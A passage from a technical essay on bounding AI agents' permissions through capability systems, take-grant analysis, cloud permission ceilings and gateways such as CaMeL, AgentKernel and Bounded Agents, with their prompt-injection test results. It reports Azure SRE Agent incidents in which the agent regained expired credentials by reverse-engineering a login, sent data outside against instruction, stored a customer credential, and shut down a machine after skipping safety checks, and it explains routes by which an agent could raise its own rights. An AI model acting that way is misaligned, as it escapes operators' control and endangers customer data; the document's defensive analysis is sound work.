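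Working out which few rights an agent needs is difficult. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. An app developer can settle an app's permissions in advance, but nobody knows an agent's task until the user types it. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write comments, but its context now contains text from strangers, which could influence how the new rights are worked out. Clearing the context first is safe but makes the agent less useful. The agent may also discover that the issue depends on a second one and have good reason to read that too, so a policy that fixes every right at the start will sometimes block legitimate work.

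### Using, sharing and withdrawing a capability

Suppose the agent that runs the booking cluster wants a sub-agent to find out why a deployment failed. The agent has a capability to read and write the deployment's folder. It can do five things with it:

- Invoke: the agent sends a request through the capability, for example to read a file. The kernel finds the entry in the agent's list, checks that it permits reading, and carries out the request.
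- Copy: the agent obtains a second token for the same folder, with the same rights.
- Weaken: the agent makes a copy with fewer rights, in this case to read but not write. A holder of the weakened copy cannot turn it back into the original.
- Delegate: the agent sends the weakened copy to the sub-agent in a message. To do this it also needs a capability for the sub-agent, since messages travel only through capabilities.
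- Revoke: the agent later cuts off the sub-agent's access.

An agent can withdraw access it has given to a sub-agent, even though nobody else can remove a capability from a program's list once the program holds it. Some researchers wrote that this limit made revocation impossible in capability systems, and Miller and colleagues reply with a method that Redell published in 1974. The agent creates a small forwarding object, gives the sub-agent a capability for that object instead of the folder, and keeps a switch for itself. The forwarder passes requests on to the folder until the agent uses the switch, which cuts the forwarder's link to the folder. The sub-agent and anyone it shared the capability with still hold it, but they all lose access to the folder through it at the same moment.

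Forwarding adds a step to each request, but two operating systems built on capabilities, KeyKOS and EROS, avoid most of the overhead by storing the destination of each chain of forwarders. More seriously, the forwarder has to be in place before the agent delegates, and the switch cannot take back what the sub-agent has already read. An operator could use the same kind of switch to revoke the agent's own rights, but only those that reached the agent through a forwarder.

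### Authority spreads only along existing connections

Miller and colleagues explain delegation with three parties. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already have capabilities for both Bob and Carol. If we draw programs and resources as points and capabilities as arrows, delegation can add an arrow only between points that some path already joined.

A capability system lets people bound, without reading any code, what a group of programs could ever obtain. If no path connects the group to a resource, the members cannot create one, however they cooperate. The same reasoning covers an agent and all its sub-agents, whatever the models output. The bound depends on knowing every connection, and a single service that grants access too freely can invalidate it. For example, if every agent can reach a directory that hands out capabilities on request, every agent has a path to everything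 in the directory.

The rule limits who can gain access to what. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked for something stronger: a way to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. A customer who gives private data to someone else's program faces this problem, and Lampson observed that there will generally be no sign of a leak.

A program that can't call any other program is nearly confined, but few useful programs can work that way. Lampson's alternative is to let a confined program call others if each is trusted or also confined. The connection rule is a natural way to enforce this, because a confined program can call only what it has a capability for. But researchers disputed for years whether the rule could enforce it.

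### Boebert's objection and the EROS proof

Military systems sort information into levels of secrecy and impose two rules. A program may read only at or below its own level, and it may write only at or above that level. The second rule, known as the *-property (pronounced "star property"), prevents a program that has read secrets from copying them to a lower level.

In 1984 Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine cannot enforce the *-property. Miller and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two programs and two areas of memory, one of each at a low level and one of each at a high level:

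1. The low program may write to the low memory, so it has a capability for doing so.
2. It stores that capability in the low memory.
3. The high program may read the low memory, so it can pick up the capability.
4. The high program can now write secrets to the low memory, which the *-property forbids.

Step 3 assumes that a program that can read data from a place can also take capabilities from it, which Miller and colleagues say is false in nearly all capability systems. The kernel stores capabilities separately from data, and reading a capability is a different operation that requires a different right. If the high program has only the right to read data from the low memory, it can't obtain the low program's capability there. Boebert's argument does work against systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, such as the Amoeba operating system, though designers have avoided the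 problem in some such systems.

This reply holds for the operating systems it was about, but it applies less well to agents, because cloud access keys and many session tokens are strings of bits. An agent that can see such a key can put it in a file, a message or a summary, and often anyone who reads the text can then use the key. Boebert's objection therefore applies to many current agent deployments. One remedy is to keep the key in a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent has no string to pass on.

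Even when a system strictly separates data from capabilities, a program that lacks a capability can get another program to use it on its behalf, provided the two can send each other data in both directions. Agents routinely take requests in ordinary language, so a rule against passing capabilities between them achieves little without limits on which agents may talk to each other.

Shapiro and Weber settled the theoretical question in 2000 with a proof about the confinement mechanism in EROS. Miller and colleagues report that, according to this result, any capability system can enforce both confinement and the *-property if it controls the transfer of data and the transfer of capabilities independently. The kernel does not confine a program automatically, so whoever starts the program has to make sure that its initial capabilities don't already lead to places where it shouldn't write. KeyKOS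 had a mechanism for this purpose called a factory, which creates new instances of a protected subsystem. The proof concerns a model of the system and doesn't cover errors in the code that implements the model. Later proofs about a kernel called seL4 address such errors.

### Covert channels

Lampson divided the ways a program can leak information into three classes. Storage channels use something the confined program can write and an outside program can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services, which could carry extra information. Covert channels use something nobody intended for communication. For example, a program's use of the processor affects how fast other programs run, and they may be able to measure the difference.

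Capabilities work well against storage channels because a program needs a capability for anything it writes to. They can restrict where a legitimate output goes but not what it contains. They do little about covert channels, because a program doesn't need a capability to slow down other programs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* says a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, so removing every bug from the kernel may leave the channel open. To close timing channels completely, the system would have to show each program a clock that depends only on that program's own activity. It is unclear whether this is possible for programs that also interact with the outside world, and trying can make the whole machine much slower.

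For most agents, legitimate output is probably a more pressing concern than covert channels. An agent writes free text for people and other programs to read, which leaves far more room for hidden or careless disclosure than a bill does. Covert channels matter more if the agent decides when other programs run, since it then controls the timing they can observe.

### A program written before the data arrives

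CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies some of these ideas to agents. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's task. Ordinary software can then check whether the program's steps and the places it sends data fit the user's request. CaMeL separates the control flow (the order of the steps) from the data flow, so text in an email can affect the values the program handles but cannot add a step. It also uses capabilities to prevent private data from leaking.

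CaMeL addresses the weakness in the comparison between agents and Hardy's compiler. The compiler was predictable because its code fixed the purpose of each file, and CaMeL gives the agent's task a fixed program too. Christodorescu and colleagues identify its main assumption, that the agent's tools have meaningful operations such as "send email". If the tools offer only clicks and keystrokes, analyzing the program reveals little about what it will do. CaMeL also suits tasks that can be planned in advance better than tasks like investigating a failed deployment, where each finding determines the next step.

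### AgentKernel's subset rule

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a layer between agents and the conventional kernel. Each agent has a signed identity card that includes a capability boundary, the largest set of rights it can ever use. The agent never holds the private key behind the card. It asks the layer to sign things for it, so it has no key to leak. The developer, the operator and the current context can each restrict the agent further, and its effective rights are the intersection of the three sets:

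S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

If one of the three parties is careless and allows too much, the other two limits still hold.

To create a sub-agent, an agent must send a request to the layer. The layer compares the requested rights with the parent's boundary, limits the depth of delegation, and issues a new card that expires no later than the parent's. The description specifies a "strict subset" of the parent's rights, which would require each generation to give up at least one right. But the formula, S_child ⊆ S_parent, also allows the two sets to be equal, so a parent can pass all its rights to its child, as existing coding agents do.

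Revoking a parent's card invalidates every card beneath it at once. Redell's forwarder has the same effect, but this method relies on a family tree that the layer maintains, so an operator can cut off a whole group of agents without having planned for it at each delegation. As with the forwarder, actions the agents have already taken remain in effect.

AgentKernel would also translate rights into limits on system calls. Before a tool runs, the layer computes which files and network addresses the tool may use and installs that list in the Linux kernel, which applies it to the tool and any process the tool starts. This would close the gap that Li and colleagues found between a checked file tool and an unchecked shell. So far AgentKernel is an architecture without results. Zou and colleagues list performance and security tests under realistic workloads as pending, and nobody has machine-checked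 the claimed properties. They also acknowledge that two of the components they have to trust are language-model classifiers, one that screens incoming text and one that judges ambiguous actions.

### The delegation guarantees of Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, offers proofs and test results for a similar idea. A gateway between the agent and its tools holds a signed record of what the agent may do in the current session. The record's scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

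S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The session also has a budget for potential damage. Each resource has a rating between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if its rating fits within the remaining budget.

The first theorem is that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one delegation to the next. The proof needs three facts: the scope does not widen, the budget's ceiling does not rise, and the sub-agent inherits whatever its parent has already spent. For example, a parent with a ceiling of 0.8 that has spent 0.3 can reach resources rated up to 0.5. Its sub-agent, with a ceiling of 0.7, starts with the same 0.3 spent and can reach resources rated up to 0.4. Without the inherited spending, the sub-agent could reach resources rated up to 0.7, beyond its parent's limit of 0.5. Like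 AgentKernel's formula, the theorem allows the set to stay the same size.

The second theorem concerns combinations of actions. An agent that may read confidential files and may also send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission, which Muruaga describes as a confused-deputy problem at the level of combined actions. The gateway therefore records which types of action have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a pair in X, the set of forbidden pairs. Suppose that every outcome the policy prohibits requires at least one pair in X, that X does not change during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. Then no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, because the gateway would refuse the action that completes the required pair.

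The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions. The hard part is making X complete. In Muruaga's tests on InjecAgent, a public set of test attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded once one pair was removed from X.

To test the gateway without relying on a model's good behaviour, Muruaga simulated a model under an attacker's control. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call directly. The tests covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack.

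| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the gateway. In fourteen, the harmful action was of the same type as the one the user had asked for, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, X lacked the relevant pair. The gateway does not examine the details of an individual action, which was a much larger weakness on InjecAgent, where 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm still worked. Most of the protection against theft comes from stealing data usually taking two recognisably different steps, while many other harms take only one.

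The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations, the agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved high-impact actions. The largest drop under the strict settings was in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The gateway added little delay, making 99% of its decisions in less than about a quarter of a millisecond on an otherwise idle laptop processor.

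Muruaga also designed attacks by an adversary who knows how the system works, and the gateway stopped 23 of 24 variants. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another, which worked because the gateway tracks past actions only within a single session. An outside team might well find more successful attacks, and mixing harmful and legitimate calls over many turns would be a harder test than inserting one call. Nobody has machine-checked these theorems either.

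Neither AgentKernel nor Muruaga's gateway is a capability system in Hardy's full sense, because both keep the name of a resource separate from the right to use it. The agent names a resource in a tool call, and a separate component checks whether the name falls within the agent's rights. Both systems limit and weaken authority as it passes down a chain, but the agent still has ambient authority over everything inside its boundary. A confused deputy therefore remains possible, and Muruaga's gateway needs additional rules about combinations and about the user's stated intent.

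### Who issues the tokens

All three systems require the agent to be outside the layer that issues or checks its rights. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude the agent, its model and its application code from the trusted computing base. They assume an intact host kernel, and they warn that their guarantees no longer hold if the agent keeps its own credentials or can reach its tools without going through the layer. Muruaga assumes an attacker can take over any one agent, including the one that directs the others, but not the gateway, the policy, the approval service or the audit store. In CaMeL, the model must not control the software that analyses and runs the agent's program, because otherwise it could change the analysis instead of the program.

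An ordinary coding agent or office assistant can satisfy this assumption if someone sets it up carefully. The booking cluster's agent does not satisfy it while it administers the machines that would run a gateway, because it could replace the gateway's policy without forging a token or breaking a signature. The theorems would then not apply to the cluster.

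## Limiting an agent that can grant permissions

Suppose the booking cluster's agent is not allowed to write to the audit log but is allowed to edit the log's access list. It can then give itself write access with one edit. An agent's current permissions are therefore a poor guide to what it could do later if they include the right to change permissions. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how to determine which permissions a program could eventually obtain, and cloud platforms now offer several ways to limit them.

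### The access matrix and the safety question

An access matrix is a grid that lists the rights each program or user (a subject) has over each resource (an object). Subjects appear among the columns as well as the rows, because one program can have rights over another. Miller and colleagues complained that the grid shows only a single moment. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) had already dealt with this by adding commands that change the grid.

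A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a short list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command checks that a program has the right "own" over a file, then enters "read", "write" or "execute" in any subject's cell for that file. That subject can be the owner itself, so a program that has "own" but not "write" can give itself "write" with one command.

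The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting grid, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. Many leaks are harmless, since any useful system lets people share things. A leak is a problem only if it can happen without the help of a subject the analyst trusts, so they suggested deleting the trusted subjects from the grid before asking the question.

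Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, point out that deleting trusted subjects from the grid can miss leaks, because an untrusted program may use a trusted subject as an intermediary. They keep trusted subjects in the grid and assume only that these subjects start no changes themselves. In the booking cluster, the human operator is a trusted subject. If the agent can take over the operator's account, an analysis that deleted the operator would miss the most important path in the system.

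### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can nevertheless run any program. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells, moving one cell left or right at each step according to a fixed table of rules. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. An access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

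1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes a further right, which only the subject at the machine's current position has over itself.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, writes the new symbol, and moves the state to the neighbouring subject. If the machine runs past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject.

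At most one command applies at any moment, so the grid goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

According to Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, the question remains undecidable even with simple commands that never delete anything and check for only two rights each. It becomes decidable if each of these commands checks for just one right. It is also decidable in principle for real computers, because their storage is limited, but this helps little in practice. Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands that create anything, the problem is as hard as any that a computer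 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known algorithms for the hardest of those problems can take exponential time.

The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers routinely write grammars that they can prove unambiguous. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but they considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about how hard this special case is.

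Li and Tripunitara found an efficient algorithm for checking safety in a well-known scheme by Graham and Denning, in which owners decide who may use their resources. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input size. They attribute the belief that safety is undecidable for all owner-controlled systems to people equating those systems with Harrison and colleagues' much more general model. A company can therefore avoid the problem by choosing permission rules with a known method of analysis, but it has to choose them before an agent starts using them.

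### Take-grant

The take-grant model is a set of rules chosen for this purpose. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments often miss something an adversary could use. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, then published a fast test for the model. It represents subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them, and there are only four ways to change the graph, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out:

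- Take: a subject with the "take" right over another point can copy any right that point has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over another point can give it any right the subject itself has.
- Create: a subject can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it has.

Taking and granting only copy existing rights, so rights spread only along existing connections, as in a capability system. A new subject is at first connected only to its creator. In a graph containing only subjects, those connected by take or grant rights are called an island. Bishop notes that any member of an island can obtain any right another member has if they all cooperate, regardless of which way the arrows between them point.

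An analyst can therefore find out whether a subject can ever obtain a right by checking whether anyone on its island has that right. A program can do this by following each arrow a fixed number of times, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. If the graph includes passive objects such as folders, checking one island may not be enough, because a chain of arrows through these objects can sometimes link two islands. Snyder reports that a linear-time test exists for these graphs too.

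Snyder also considers theft, in which a subject obtains a right even though no original holder grants it to anyone. Theft is usually the more relevant case for an agent, because the log's owner is unlikely to grant it write access but may have left it a way to take that access from another program.

### The booking cluster as a permission graph

A diagram of the part of the cluster relevant to the audit log needs only a few arrows. A program called the collector writes the log, and a human operator manages both the collector and the agent.

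| Holder | Rights | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Take and grant | Sub-agent |
| Agent | Read and write | Booking service's settings |
| Agent | Read | Audit log |
| Collector | Write | Audit log |
| Operator | Grant | Agent |
| Operator | Take and grant | Collector |

If everyone cooperates, the agent can gain the right to write to the log, because the operator can take that right from the collector and grant it to the agent. But the company trusts the operator not to do this. If we keep the operator in the graph and assume that they start no changes, only the agent, its sub-agents and the collector can act.

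The agent and its sub-agent then have three rights over the resources in the table: reading the settings, writing the settings and reading the log. When one grants a right to the other or takes one from it, it only copies a right that the pair already has. If the agent creates a thousand more sub-agents, it gains rights over them but none over the log. The agent and its sub-agents have no take or grant rights over the collector, and it has none over them. However many steps they take, they can't gain any other right over the resources in the table, including the right to write to the log.

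Now suppose the company lets the agent issue credentials for every account in the cluster, because staff keep getting locked out. In the graph, this gives the agent a take right over both the collector and the operator's account. The agent can then acquire the collector's right to write to the log and every right the operator has.

A more direct mistake is to let the agent grant rights that it doesn't have. In Harrison and colleagues' model, this would be a command that checks that the agent is an administrator and then enters any right in any cell. Because the agent can name itself as the recipient, it can get every right, which removes the limit and makes the safety question easy to answer.

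Even the favourable version of the graph has two limits. First, a safe model is not enough to make a system secure, because Bishop also requires the system to implement the model correctly. Second, the bound covers only rights, not information, as with the connection rule for capabilities, though Bishop gives separate rules for tracing where information could flow.

### Ceilings in Kubernetes and AWS

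Kubernetes, open-source software that many companies use to manage clusters, has a version of the rule that an administrator can grant only the permissions it has. Administrators put permissions into roles and then bind those roles to users or programs. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can create, change or bind a role only if they already have every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster.

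Two permissions are exceptions. "Escalate" lets its holder put any permission into a role, and "bind" lets its holder assign a role without having the permissions in it. An unrestricted "escalate" is the unlimited granting right from the booking example. An administrator can make "bind" much narrower by restricting it to named roles. In the documentation's example, a user can assign three standard roles within one namespace, which is a named subdivision of the cluster. An agent with that right could set up accounts for new services, but couldn't design a more powerful role for itself.

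The rule can't apply to the first administrator, who has to grant permissions before having them. Kubernetes solves this with a special credential that gives full control of the cluster, so the limit on everyone else also depends on who holds that credential.

The rule also covers only edits to roles and bindings, but some ordinary permissions have a similar effect. Kubernetes leaves secrets, its stored passwords and keys, out of its standard read-only role because they can include the credentials of other accounts. An account that can create programs may also gain rights, since a program may run under an account with more permissions than its creator has. In take-grant terms, reading secrets and creating programs can each amount to a take right, and an analyst who drew the booking cluster's graph from its list of administrators alone would miss these arrows.

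*Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a different approach to delegation, in which a policy sets the maximum permissions a user can have. This boundary grants nothing by itself. In general, users can do only what both their ordinary permissions and their boundary allow, much like the intersection of limits in AgentKernel.

AWS gives the example of an administrator, María, who wants her colleague Zhang to create users for the company. Zhang may give new users whatever permissions they need, but he has to attach a boundary that María wrote, which blocks access to the company's logs. If he forgets to attach it, the request to create the user fails. He can't edit the boundary or remove it from any user, but María can still change it.

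Zhang can still grant rights that he doesn't have. His own boundary keeps him out of S3, Amazon's storage service, but he can create a user who has access to it. AWS acknowledges that María is effectively trusting Zhang with S3. If an agent had Zhang's job, it could get any access that María's boundary allows for new users, so someone who checked only the agent's own permissions would underestimate its access. Zhang can also reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María. He could therefore get around her limits if the company had a second powerful administrator whose account she forgot to protect.

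If an AWS permissions boundary omits a service, a policy attached to a resource in that service can sometimes still give a user access. An explicit deny in the boundary blocks this, so it is safer to explicitly deny access to an audit log than to just leave the log off the list of what the boundary allows.

A company with several AWS accounts can also use a policy set outside an account to limit what its users can do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies apply to every user the account manages, including its root user, who otherwise has complete control. If the policy forbids an action, a local administrator can't get around it by granting itself every permission. An agent can therefore be a full administrator of the account that runs the booking service and still be bound by a limit it can't edit.

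These policies do not apply to the organisation's management account, or to certain roles that AWS services use on a customer's behalf. They therefore do not limit an agent that runs in the management account. AWS cites this exemption in its security guidance as one reason not to run workloads there. If someone with control of the management account turns off this type of policy, AWS detaches every such policy in the organisation, and turning it back on does not reattach them.

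### Administrators on Windows

On a single Windows machine, Microsoft doesn't promise a comparable limit on an administrator's access to the kernel. In the list of security boundaries reproduced by The Windows Club, Microsoft includes one between ordinary programs and the kernel but adds that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary." Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, quotes Microsoft explaining that administrators are part of the trusted computing base and so are not strongly isolated from the kernel. Narrower administrative groups don't always provide a boundary either. For example, Microsoft says the group that manages virtual machines on Windows servers isn't meant to be a security boundary from full administrators.

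A company that gives an agent administrator rights on a Windows machine should therefore assume that the agent can also change what the kernel does. A monitor on the same machine may well work for years, but Microsoft doesn't promise that it would withstand an administrator's attempts to disable it. The limits on a Windows administrator are therefore weaker than those on an administrator in an AWS member account, even though both are called administrators.

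### Dividing the administrator's job

A ceiling limits what one administrator can do. Another approach, which security engineers call separation of duty, is to divide a sensitive task so that no party can complete it alone. For example, one account might write a new access rule and another put it into effect. Two-person approval is a stricter version in which two people must authorise the same action.

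Separation of duty and approval by a second person both depend on the safety question, which is whether rights can leak to an unauthorised party. *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* (2001) explains that people need to verify that rights cannot leak before they can be sure that a configuration enforces separation of duty. If the booking cluster's agent can assign roles freely, it can write a rule under one account and activate it under another. If it can create staff accounts, it can also supply the second approver. The agent must not be able to change the approvers' accounts or the software that counts approvals.

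Microsoft applies a form of this to its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. When the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow one from a person. According to Microsoft's documentation, only someone with the product's administrator role can approve the request, and the result names the approver. The action still fails if the approver's own permissions don't cover it. Approval therefore can't give the agent a permission that neither it nor the approver has.

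Designers have also divided the administrative software. Xen, a widely used hypervisor, traditionally uses one control virtual machine to manage all the others, so a fault there can affect every customer on the physical machine. In 2011, Colp, Nanavati and colleagues, in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, presented Xoar, a modified version of Xen that splits the control machine into single-purpose components. A thesis on the same system, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2011), describes how each component has only the privileges it needs, and how customers can specify and audit which components they share with others. Xoar can also restart components at regular intervals, which limits how long an attacker can use a compromised one. The thesis reports low performance overhead and no loss of existing functions.

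Self-service cloud computing, a 2012 design that also modifies Xen, divides administrative authority between the provider and its customers. The provider's administrative domain manages the machine as a whole but can't inspect the contents of customers' virtual machines, which each customer administers through a separate domain. An agent in the provider's position could then run the service without being able to read what is in it, whereas conventional administrators can usually do both.

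Neither design was made for AI agents. Dividing the software achieves little if one agent receives the credentials for every part. In the booking cluster, one agent might manage the separate components that start programs, assign storage and issue accounts, so the company would still have a single administrator.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, two of Microsoft's engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, described what the company had learned from a year of running the Azure SRE Agent in production. Their article, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, reports four incidents that led to a redesign. None involved an attacker, and each exposed a mistaken assumption:

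- Microsoft assumed that only the harness could obtain credentials. In an early test, the agent's access to GitHub expired, and it obtained new access by working out the login procedure from the harness's code and asking a researcher to complete it.
- Microsoft assumed that an instruction would keep data inside the system. The agent could not read a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a public text-recognition service.
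- Microsoft assumed that a sensitive value would stay where the agent found it. During an investigation, the agent came across a customer's credential. It copied the value into both its report and its long-term memory, adding a reminder that the credential was off limits.
- Microsoft assumed that the agent would stop if it couldn't complete its safety checks. When a logging service failed after the third of five checks, the agent relied on the memory of a similar case and shut down a virtual machine anyway.

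The first incident is the clearest example of an agent increasing its own rights. It also casts doubt on approval by a single person, because the researcher completed the login at the agent's request. People who approve such requests often rely on the agent's own explanation of why it needs something.

Microsoft responded with controls outside the agent's reach. Code that the model writes now runs in a small virtual machine, separate from the harness, and can contact only permitted addresses. Programs inside that machine receive only a placeholder credential, valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A proxy outside the machine replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves. The agent also never has more authority than the person it is working for, so a junior employee can't use it to gain an administrator's rights.

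These measures don't address the fourth incident, in which the agent used a right it legitimately had. Microsoft argues against having a person approve every step, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan between any two of them. A person who has to approve each meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Approving only the plan leaves everything after it unchecked.

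As an alternative, Microsoft proposes a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions go ahead, and the rest wait for a person to review them. Restarting a test machine and restarting a critical server may use the same command, so a rule based only on commands would treat them the same.

The argument about workload is convincing, but the company's practice is more cautious than its proposal. At the time of the article, the agent could read freely, every change needed human approval and deletions were blocked. Mehta and Agarwal call the scoring layer the least settled part of the design, and they don't report how often it makes mistakes. If the guard depends on a model's judgement, it will have the same weakness as the model-based monitors that Christodorescu and colleagues criticised.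 The shutdown in the virtual machine incident went through a path that the approval policy didn't cover, so the incident doesn't show that human approval failed. A person who had seen the request might have stopped it.

Microsoft also reports more recent gaps that are now closed. One let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Another let an outside tool server expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved the server, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. A company that analysed its permission graph when it first connected that server would have unknowingly had an outdated graph.

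### Does a useful administrator need broad rights?

Administrators have broad rights because nobody can predict which machine will fail. An agent that has to wait for permission during an outage may be able to do little more than report the problem. Narrow permissions also take up staff time. According to Kubernetes' documentation, broad grants are easier to administer than the more secure alternatives. Microsoft advertises that its agent can run any action available through Azure's command line. A company that restricts its agent too tightly may end up giving it full access during an emergency, which is probably the worst time to make that decision.

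This is a good argument for broad rights over workloads, such as restarting programs, moving them and changing their memory limits, but a much weaker one for the right to change rights. Most of the permissions a cluster administrator grants are probably routine, and an agent could grant them by assigning roles from a list that people have approved, as in the Kubernetes example. For less predictable needs, a boundary like María's lets the agent create new permissions within a fixed maximum. Only changes to the maximum have to go to someone else, and two-person approval is practical if such changes are rare. I know of no published figures on how often they occur.

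However, the ceiling can cause an outage. AWS warns that a policy applied across an organisation without testing can lock users out of important services. An agent subject to that policy could diagnose the problem but not fix it, so the service would stay down until a person with the right account responded. Companies that want a ceiling have to accept this risk and keep such a person available.

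A harder problem is that the two kinds of right cannot always be separated. The booking agent's main job is to start programs, and in Kubernetes this can give it the authority of whatever account a program runs under. The agent would be useless without the right to start programs, but that right may also let it get around limits set inside the cluster. The company can restrict which accounts new programs may use, but it would be safer to put anything the agent must never control in a separate account, under a policy the agent has no right to edit.

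## Letting an agent schedule and allocate without owning the boundary

To be useful as an administrator, the booking cluster's agent has to start programs and allocate processor time and memory. It could choose which program runs next while a lower layer, outside its control, limits the damage a bad choice can do. How well this works depends on what the lower layer restricts.

An operator who does not trust a scheduler might want four things for the monitor:

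- Integrity: the scheduler cannot alter the monitor's code or data, or the kernel's.
- Eventual progress: if the monitor is ready to run, it does run at some point.
- Timeliness: the monitor runs soon enough to be useful.
- Fairness: the monitor gets a reasonable share of the processor compared with other programs.

### Hydra's policy modules

Hydra was the kernel of an experimental computer with up to sixteen processors, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built between 1971 and 1977. They wanted ordinary, unprivileged programs to do most of an operating system's work, including scheduling. According to *The Hydra System*, experimenting in a kernel's privileged code is risky because any error there can make the whole system fail.

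Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, describe a design principle they call policy/mechanism separation, in which ordinary programs make policy and the kernel supplies the mechanisms that carry it out. They assumed that any policy program has bugs and may even be malevolent, so the kernel had to prevent it from damaging other programs or monopolising a resource. The system also had to be fast, and switching from the kernel to a policy program and back for every scheduling decision would have taken too long.

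Their compromise was a simple scheduler inside the kernel, with settings that programs outside the kernel, called policy modules, could change. The scheduler runs the highest-priority process that is ready, and processes of equal priority take turns. A policy module chooses each process's priority and the length of its turns. Several modules can be active at once, each responsible for different processes. At intervals the module specifies, the kernel returns a process to it, and the module can change the settings or remove the process from memory to make room for others. Between those moments, the kernel schedules the process without involving the module.

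Hydra's kernel still needed some policy of its own, since two modules could both give their processes top priority. In 1975 Levin and colleagues wrote that this remaining policy settled conflicting requests for physical resources only as far as fairness required. Wulf and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 1981 that the kernel scheduler "could attempt" to give each module an equitable share. The limit on a module's policy is therefore also a policy that someone has to set. If the agent sets it, separating policy from mechanism no longer protects anyone from the agent.

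Later kernels took the idea further. An exokernel, which Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole proposed in 1995, gives applications low-level access to hardware and lets libraries build files and other conveniences on top. A microkernel keeps only a few basic mechanisms and leaves most services to ordinary programs. *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) argues for this separation in data centres, where policies built into each machine's kernel add needless complexity and hurt performance, while the cluster collects plenty of measurements that nobody fully uses. An AI agent that administers a cluster could use those measurements to write a policy for each kind of work. Several recent systems try to do roughly that on a single machine.

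### Linux's sched_ext

Hydra's modules could change only a few settings. With sched_ext, a feature of Linux since version 6.12, a policy is a program that runs inside the kernel and can implement any scheduling algorithm. Policies use eBPF, a system for loading small programs into a running Linux kernel after an automatic check. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page describes what happens to a task, which is a program or a part of one that the kernel schedules separately:

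1. A loader program submits the policy. The kernel's verifier examines the code and rejects it if it might access the wrong memory or never finish.
2. When a task becomes ready to run, the policy suggests a processor. The suggestion is not binding, and the kernel ignores it if the task has no permission to use that processor.
3. The policy puts the task in a queue, which can be one of the kernel's or one of its own.
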